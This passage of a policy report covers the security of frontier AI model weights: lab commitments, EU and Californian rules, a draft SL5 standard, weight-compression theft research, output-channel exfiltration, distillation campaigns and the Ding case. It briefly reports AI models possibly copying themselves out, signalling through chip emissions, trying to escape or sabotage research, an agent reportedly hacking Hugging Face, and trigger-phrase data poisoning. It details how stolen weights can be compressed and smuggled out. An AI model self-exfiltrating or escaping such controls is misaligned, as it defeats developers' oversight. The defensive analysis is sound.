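Much less is public about other companies. The Financial Times report covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers. It competes with the other developers it is judging, but most outside experts believe the same.

Google DeepMind has described its security aims in RAND's terms. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection in line with SL2 for models that give serious help with hacking or biological weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations apply to models that reach a given ability, and outsiders can't learn from them what level the company has reached. Google has defended itself against state hackers for much longer than the newer companies have, which is some reason to expect better security. But RAND gives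 Google as an example of an organisation that suffered a severe breach despite heavy investment in security, because hackers had gained the ability to alter its source code.

Independent graders mostly assess companies' overall safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A poor overall grade is only indirect evidence about theft, because a company could guard its weights well and do little else for safety. Weight security also matters less for DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models. xAI is more worrying because it doesn't publish the weights of its newest models and is trying to overtake the leaders.

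### What companies have promised

Company policies once tied security to what a model could do. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-3 protection for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic expected that such a model would need stronger protection that would stop states from stealing the weights.

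Anthropic has since dropped its lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Those plans are in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a set of goals on which Anthropic publicly grades its progress. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic announced in April that it had done so.

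Anthropic defends the change by arguing that protection against the strongest states may be more than any single company can achieve without help from governments, so a firm promise might force a careful company to stop while less careful ones continued. But a list of goals doesn't oblige the company to stop if its models become very dangerous before its security improves. thezvi thinks such policies were originally meant to have companies agree in advance what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, and he now expects companies to change the threshold if it gets in their way. He nevertheless thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about what to release.

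Outside checks are still mostly optional. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August report. Such a review could help settle the dispute over RAND's rating, because a reviewer with access could examine the blacked-out passages without publishing them.

### What the law requires

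The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to choose defences to match. Insider threats include AI models that might copy themselves out. The chapter does not set a RAND level, and a company can probably comply without being able to stop a leading intelligence agency. METR (2025) has published a template, based mainly on this chapter, that developers can adapt into their own safety and security frameworks.

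The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, to the authorities. The first report is due within five days of the company finding out. The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce the Act's rules on such models from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

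California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. Developers can choose their own level of protection, but the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they break the law, for example by not following their published framework.

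Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a spy agency had copied its best model might therefore not have to report it under that part of the law. The European rule is stricter because companies must report a theft even if it harms no one. Both rules depend on the company discovering the theft, and neither guarantees that the public will hear about it. From January 2027, the Californian office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

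## What it would take to stop a determined state

The European and Californian rules let companies choose which attackers to defend against. A company that wanted to keep out the most capable states would need SL5, which RAND (2024) judged impossible at the time. RAND's outline of SL5 has eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company might defend against a determined state. It is a first draft (version 0.1) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The draft covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead. It is aimed at a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, so that its best model is worth more inside the company than as a product.

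### The draft standard, piece by piece

The company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. A hacker abroad could no longer get in through a malicious email or a badly protected website, and would need a person, a device or infected data to carry the attack onto the network. Researchers would lose direct access to the web and to online code libraries, because all outside data would have to be screened in a separate area first. The network could extend to offices in cities such as San Francisco, so researchers might not have to move. In a 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart said that none of the leading engineers wanted to live next to a data centre in the desert.

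Inside this network, the company would keep its best models in weight enclaves, isolated parts of a data centre from which very little data can leave. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed could run there, so an intruder who took over a researcher's computer couldn't simply run a program that copies the weights. This rule would also prevent researchers from writing and running code interactively in the enclave. Someone studying how the model represents a concept would have to submit each new version of the experiment for testing. Experiments that don't need the weights, including ones designed by AI, could run elsewhere on the network under looser rules.

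Each enclave has to fit in a single building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. This removes the fast connections between data centres that a thief might use. It also makes training one model at several sites hard, because staff would have to carry the data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative.

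The buildings would follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with continuous barriers on all sides, almost no windows, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Shielding and filtered power supplies would prevent spies outside from using stray radio signals or changes in power use to work out what the computers are doing. The racks that hold the weights would get a second layer of shielding, which cuts the power of a signal by a factor of ten billion. This layer would also guard against a model trying to send messages by varying its chips' emissions. Staff would have to work without phones, wireless devices or video calls.

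The chips need changes too. In an ordinary server, the main processor can often read the memory of the AI chips attached to it. Under the draft, the weights would stay encrypted until they were inside the AI chip, and the chip would encrypt its results before sending them out. It would also refuse to run unsigned code. A hacker who controlled the server, or a technician who tapped a cable, would get only scrambled data. Engineers call this confidential computing, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it fourth among the field's most important priorities.

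Current chips don't fully provide this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for it, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Engineers could prevent this by allowing only sequences they have checked, but researchers would then have to wait for approval before trying a new kind of calculation.

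Two people would have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their encryption keys, a rule that nuclear sites also use. If one employee in 200 secretly worked for another state, as Dean assumed, about one in 40,000 randomly chosen pairs would consist of two spies. The protection is weaker if a spy can choose a partner or trick an honest colleague into approving. Researchers would also have to wait for a second person before any sensitive operation, even when a training run fails at night.

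The company would vet its staff in five tiers. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and for the top two tiers the company would also interview the employee and people who know them. It would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 for the highest. People in the third tier would have to report foreign contacts, those in the fourth would also report travel, and those in the fifth would accept restrictions after leaving the company. These measures would make it harder to plant an agent or blackmail an employee, but they would invade employees' privacy and slow hiring.

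Taken literally, the draft would require nearly every researcher to either pass the strictest vetting or work under constant escort. Every computer on the network has to be in a secure area, where anyone below the fifth and highest vetting tier needs an escort at all times. The draft describes that tier as a role for "custodians" of the weights, which suggests far fewer people than the company would have to clear for most researchers to work unescorted.

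Finally, the company would check its suppliers and require them to check theirs. It would inspect important parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and try out a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. These checks are meant to catch counterfeit parts and equipment tampered with in transit. A flaw planted during manufacture is the most dangerous kind, because it could bypass every other protection on the chip. The checks would probably make researchers wait longer for new hardware.

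### Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder may get past all of these measures, so the draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit is built into the hardware and still works if the intruder controls every computer inside. If *M* is the size of the model, *c* the factor by which the thief compresses it and *R* the maximum rate, then

time to copy the model = *M*/(*c* × *R*).

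Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a rate. The table uses 0.1 megabytes a second and a two-terabyte model. It also assumes, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance each day that the security team notices the theft.

| Compression | Data to send | Time needed | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 231 days | 10 per cent |
| Sixteenfold | 125 gigabytes | 14 days | 86 per cent |
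| Hundredfold | 20 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 98 per cent |

These times suppose that the thief can use the whole connection, which would leave nothing for the researchers and probably attract attention.

At this rate, 8.6 gigabytes can leave in a day, or almost three million pages of plain text. A company that expected a thief to compress the model sixteenfold could cut the limit by the same factor. The theft would then take 231 days again, and about 180,000 pages could still leave each day. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and it does not protect algorithmic secrets, which may fit on a single page.

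### How far a thief can compress a model

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a thief could make a model. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

The researchers divided a model's weights into small groups, found a limited set of typical patterns, and replaced each group with a reference to the nearest pattern. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, one to four times, then rebuilt the model and trained it further. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. Both models they tested come from the Chinese Qwen2 family and normally use 16 bits for each weight.

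| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost less than two points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, though it is closer to fourteenfold. A leading conventional method left the same model scoring no better than chance at that size. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about one seven-thousandth of the number the developer used to train the model. A model with random weights still scored no better than chance after the same training, so the abilities must have come from the compressed file.

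The larger model lost much more, perhaps because it got only 50 million tokens of repair training. Brown and colleagues still suspect that large models are easier to compress. They shrank the weights of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model 160-fold with little numerical error. But they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked, so their claim that a thief could achieve hundredfold compression is unproven.

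A frontier model may also be less compressible, because companies often store weights with only eight or four bits each. If a two-terabyte file uses eight bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it only sevenfold, and the theft in the earlier example would take 33 days.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences:

- They trained a model to have less regular weights, which made it 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.
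- They repeatedly rearranged the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. A thief can partly undo this with standard mathematics. The researchers recovered a single layer cheaply but found a whole model much harder.
- They hid a watermark in the weights that records where and when the company stored that copy. It takes about a tenth of a second to add and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens.

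The researchers favour the watermark because it takes so few resources. It can't prevent a theft, but it could help the company identify a stolen model and trace it to the data centre it came from. The watermark may not survive a determined thief's attempts to remove it. They did not test deliberate removal, and repairing the smaller compressed model took about 800 times as much training as they used to test the watermark.

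### Internal models and public services

A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second suits a model that works inside the company. An AI researcher can run thousands of experiments in the enclave and send out a page of results. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave, or having the model send out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out.

A public service has to send out much more data. Brown and colleagues assume that a popular service has 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to three terabytes a day, or 35 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a two-terabyte model in 16 hours.

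In practice the thief would have to hide the weights in normal-looking answers. Brown and colleagues suppose that the thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. On their assumptions, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model would take this long:

| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
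| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A company could reduce the risk by generating images, speech and video on other servers, so that only text leaves the servers that hold the most valuable weights.

Text can also be compressed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in February 2024, proposes that the company put a weaker model, which it could accept losing, both inside and outside the secure data centre. Because the weaker model can predict most of the stronger one's words, the secure side would need to send only enough data to correct its predictions. Greenblatt thought this might shrink the text a hundredfold. He gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop anyone from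 stealing the weights without physically entering the data centre, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful defence, but noted that he was not a security expert.

Companies can also check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates how likely it is that the declared model produced each token without tampering, and uses this to calculate the most data a thief could have hidden. The method does not protect against a model that intentionally reveals its own weights.

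RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, with some considering them extremely useful and easy to tolerate and others expecting them to fail and seriously harm legitimate use. Each side could be right about different services. The draft standard doesn't allow any part of the secure network to be open to the public, so a company would probably sell a weaker model from ordinary data centres and keep its best one for internal use.

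### Time and money

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes that the buildings, chips and trained staff will already be in place when a company makes that decision. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a company that asks for these features after the chips go on sale has to wait for a later generation.

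Other estimates vary mostly because they assume different amounts of preparation and help.

| Source | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as reported by SecurityWeek | Up to five years | Covers the hardest measures, counted from 2024 |
| Dean | 12 months from SL3 to SL5 | Top-priority government help and AI that is better than people at cybersecurity |
| Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* | Two to three years | A national programme across many government agencies |
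| Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months | Companies begin long preparations now |

Dean's estimate applies only to weights, and he expected algorithmic secrets to take longer to secure. In the workshop polls he cited, many respondents expected reaching SL5 to take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. Twelve months looks optimistic for a company at SL3 that has not prepared. Superhuman AI could quickly check and rewrite software, but it would speed up construction and chip production less. Dean expected China to reach SL5 a few months sooner, partly because it would already have gathered its AI work in one place.

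Even the task force's timetable may be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its successor without human help. If those forecasts are right, companies will have the models that most need SL5 before they can protect them at that level.

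Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre already costs about $38 billion, and it is unclear how much of his estimate would pay for security. He recommends starting with small prototypes that run models but don't train them. These would test the design and, in an emergency, could house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training.

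Lost research time is harder to estimate. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that government clearances took too long for the industry, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. To avoid the worst of this, the draft allows city offices and freer experiments outside the enclaves, but nobody has yet run a leading AI company under its rules.

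### What the standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues identify three problems that could change the design. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough, because it can't search government intelligence files, and they have no settled way to check employees from other countries. Privacy laws in states such as California may also restrict how closely the company monitors staff.

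The second problem is poisoned data. An attacker could publish text or code that causes a model trained on it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Cutting an enclave's network off from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model still needs training data from outside. The draft calls for automated screening and human review of whatever the software flags, but acknowledges that no current method reliably stops a skilled attacker. Reviewers could also be overwhelmed. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a billion documents, they would have 100,000 harmless ones to read.

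The third is whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a leading state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. If even this is too weak for traffic between enclaves, companies may have to train each of their best models in a single building.

The question of who decides whether a building passes gets less attention. The draft lets the company's own security chief certify it, but also asks whether such a certificate would mean much.

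### Whether SL5 is achievable at all

Some sceptics think that no measures can protect model weights in daily use if a leading state makes stealing them a top intelligence priority. The company has to decrypt the weights somewhere to use them, and it depends on employees and suppliers whom the state may have spent years cultivating. These sceptics also expect companies to resist the strictest requirements, such as complete isolation, and to adopt a weaker substitute while claiming the same level of security.

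RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, by contrast, concludes that a developer could build SL5 data centers for running finished models today with proven technology. They would use devices that let data travel in only one direction and components mathematically proven to behave as intended. The software would be fixed, and few people or connections could reach the machines. RAND recommends such data centers for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

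The two sides are partly talking about different things. A sealed building that runs one finished model is much easier to defend than a company where hundreds of researchers change the model every day, and the sceptics' case is strongest for the company. Their prediction that companies will weaken the rules is also plausible, since the draft itself already looks for ways round several of them. But even if the sceptics are right, imperfect protection can still provide extra time, as Karnofsky argued.

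### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The threat is changing while companies prepare. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. Earlier that year, an unpublished Anthropic draft quoted by NDTV had warned that coming models would find and exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

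In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They also argued that defenders had a chance to use AI to repair weaknesses that had built up over years. Some of the signatories sell AI for this purpose, but the hundreds of repairs Mozilla made to Firefox in April support the claim.

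Attackers probably have the advantage for now across the internet as a whole. As CNN (2026) pointed out, they need only one way in, whereas defenders have to protect everything. Attackers can also use a new tool immediately. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly because they have to test it, get approval and install it on important systems without breaking them.

A weight enclave is easier to defend. It runs a small amount of software, all of which the company chooses, and the company can have its best model search every program for flaws before signing it. The company doesn't have to wait for volunteers to write a fix or for millions of customers to install one. An outside attacker may be unable to get a copy of the code to study.

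AI helps less against bribery, burglary or a planted chip, which an attacker would rely on more if the software became very hard to break. It also brings a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to trick an AI system that reviews code or watches for intruders. The models inside the enclave might also try to escape or sabotage research. Many of the draft's measures would hinder them, but the draft does not yet include any designed specifically for that danger.

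## Losing capabilities without losing the weights

Even a flawless enclave for a model's weights can't stop a rival from paying to use the model and training on its answers, or from hiring an engineer who remembers how the company built it. Chinese models trail American ones by only six to eight months, although nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. China's own research presumably explains part of why the gap is so small, and training on American models' answers and hiring people who know how they were built may explain much of the rest.

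### How distillation works

Distillation involves a teacher, the model whose abilities someone wants, and a student, the model they want to improve. The developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks and saves its answers, along with its written reasoning if the service reveals it. Software or people then discard the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works. Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. If the question is *x* and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

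loss = −[log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

where P is the probability the student gives to each token. The loss is zero if the student is certain of every token in the teacher's answer.

A company that distils its own model can use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, as well as the text it produced, so the student learns more from each example. Outsiders usually see only the text, but they can partly make up for this by having the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

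Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So few examples can help because the model being trained already contains a great deal of knowledge and mainly has to learn how to use it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

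Distillation works best for skills that are fully visible in the text and easy to check, such as solving maths problems or writing short programs. It works less well for broad knowledge, because the teacher model's outputs cover only what someone thinks to ask about. Long tasks are also harder to learn this way, because the student model makes mistakes that the teacher's examples don't show how to recover from. CAISI's tests fit this pattern. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on competition maths but fell far behind on an unpublished software-engineering test. But training a model to do well on public tests would produce similar results.

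A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's refusals unless the developer leaves them in the training examples. But the teacher's safeguards limit what a rival can collect. If a filter blocks questions about dangerous viruses, the rival gets no answers to train on, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the refusals and ask anything.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

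| Company | Period | Alleged teachers | Detail alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Sought reasoning, legal and writing skills for its V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Sought software-engineering and customer-service skills |
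| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Sought coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Collected billions of tokens |

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is, and through grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes another method from the advisory, in which users asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

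The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no logs or account records that an outsider could check. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the agencies may have meant those versions and got the period wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use.

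None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). This is a fair defence of distillation, which AsiaOne notes is not illegal, but it doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts to get round restrictions.

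Chinese researchers have published papers about training on American models' answers, so there is little doubt that distillation happens. The agencies' claim that it is the "core" of these companies' strategy is much less certain. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

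The alleged volume doesn't settle the question. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3, but carefully chosen examples improve a model far more per token than ordinary web pages do. The agencies also object that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its final training run omits the cost of distilled data. At $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost only $250,000. The figure also omits the larger amount that the American companies spent developing the abilities.

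### Making distillation harder

The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. Sharing makes sense because a rival can spread its requests so thinly that no single company notices. But it also shows more companies how customers use AI.

Detection will produce many false alarms if distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts will be innocent. Many of the innocent ones will probably belong to companies that run AI agents all day, which are among the AI provider's best customers.

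The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web points out that some ordinary customers would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies report that Chinese developers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the intended targets may notice before an innocent customer does. Slowing down a suspicious account or asking for proof of identity would do less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

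Companies can also hide the model's reasoning, but customers then lose a useful way to check its answers. Hiding it doesn't always work. In October the security firm Xint reported a flaw that let its researchers move OpenAI's reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

In May, Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the American government's plans would worry Chinese developers. There is now some evidence that companies' own safeguards are having an effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule, which one unnamed person blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that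 month, and says it performs as well as models about three or four times its size. It will be hard to tell how much the safeguards contribute to any further delays, because on 19 November the US also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### Why research secrets are harder to hold

Distillation gives a rival some of an existing model's abilities, while algorithmic secrets can help it build better models of its own. After consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security scale to these secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. They include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it more cheaply.

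A company can keep model weights on a few secure servers, but researchers discuss methods in meetings, write them into code and remember them. Some of the most important insights are short, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that even one as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can work out other insights from a product's behaviour. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, rivals know that the approach works.

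RAND's team kept the 38 routes for stealing weights and added six, including surveillance, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting employees to reveal secrets in conversation. Experts considered human spying and careless talk the highest-priority threats. They also judged that amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights. Each insight level adds measures to those that already protect the weights.

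| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices | Small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, travel rules, reporting of relationships | Severe |
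| ISL5 | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody working in more than one of the most secret compartments | Fundamental change to how the company works |

Compartments limit what a single spy can learn, but they can also keep researchers from combining their ideas. ISL4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers because these tools can expose secret code. The experts largely agreed that the upper levels would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

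The value of protecting a secret method depends on how long rivals would take to discover it independently. If they are likely to find it within three months, protecting it gains the company at most three months. ISL2 is worth having even then because it costs so little. ISL4 makes sense mainly for the few methods that rivals would take a year or more to find, and a company can apply it to those alone.

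### A kilobyte and two terabytes

Dean defined a company as secure if an attacker can't get a tenth of its most important ten kilobytes of new ideas each month. That tenth is one kilobyte, about a third of a page, which could carry the company's most useful ideas. He compared it with two terabytes a month for stealing the company's weights and described the difference as about a millionfold, but it is two billionfold. At the 0.1 megabytes a second used earlier, the draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data would delay a kilobyte by a hundredth of a second.

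Dean also estimated how many people at the leading American company had access to more than a tenth of its most useful recent secrets, and what share of them were passing secrets to China.

| Time | Staff with access | Staff passing secrets to China |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| 2026 | About 2,000 | Up to about 20 |
| During 2027 | About 200 | 1, until August |
| End of 2027 | About 100 | None |

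The drop in 2027 depends on AI doing most of the research, so that the company can exclude most of its staff. A company that still needs 2,000 researchers can't do this. In Dean's forecast, secrets become safe from the strongest states only in 2028, after the weights do. These figures are guesses. Dean also thought that in early 2025 someone might be able to get important insights just by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

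### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution, that of Ding, involves documents rather than remembered ideas. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He still worked at Google in December 2023, 19 months after the uploads began, when he downloaded the files to his own computer.

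In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September a court sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and its funds.

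Ding left a trail of uploaded files, but the espionage charges against him still failed. An engineer who joins a rival and uses a method from memory leaves much less evidence. Trade-secret law can punish some thefts and may deter others, but it can't take an idea back from a rival who has already used it.

### What weight security still buys

A rival gains something different from each kind of leak:

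| What leaks | What the rival gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly all of one model's abilities, almost immediately | Chips to run the model |
| Answers | Some abilities of a model it can use | A good model of its own and time to train it |
| Secrets | Better or cheaper future models | Chips, data and engineers |

American models are six to eight months ahead of Chinese models despite distillation and whatever secrets have already leaked. Unless a state has secretly stolen frontier weights, this gap is roughly the lead that weight security can protect while distillation and leaks continue. It would be enough for Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan B needs one to three years, so it would probably also require much better protection of secrets, stricter limits on distillation and tight control of chips.

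If a company keeps its best model internal, outsiders can't query it, so they have almost no way to distill it. Stealing the weights then becomes the only quick way to get the model's abilities, which makes weight security more important. The company also gives up sales of its best product. The company's research secrets can still leak, but a rival needs time and compute to turn them into a model of similar ability.

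Weight security also provides most of the protection that a staged release needs. A criminal who steals secrets is unlikely to have a dangerous model within weeks, and a few vetted customers are easier to watch for distillation than millions of ordinary ones. An intruder could still collect the model's answers, as those who used Mythos Preview for two weeks could have. After general release, filters have to keep the most dangerous answers out of rivals' training data.

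Distillation weakens deterrence in a similar way to theft, because sabotaging the teacher model leaves the student model running. But the student is usually weaker than a stolen copy would be, so the threat of sabotage deters more than it would after a theft.

Weight security alone gives a long pause less protection, because a cheat can also get by with fewer chips by stealing or inventing better training methods. Distillation could also stay under the training limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Based on the figures for DeepSeek V3's original training, training it once on ten billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 2 × 10^21 operations, which is a fiftieth of the limit on further training and below the level at which inspectors have to approve a run. The treaty's limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters would be a greater obstacle.

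## Controlling large amounts of computing power

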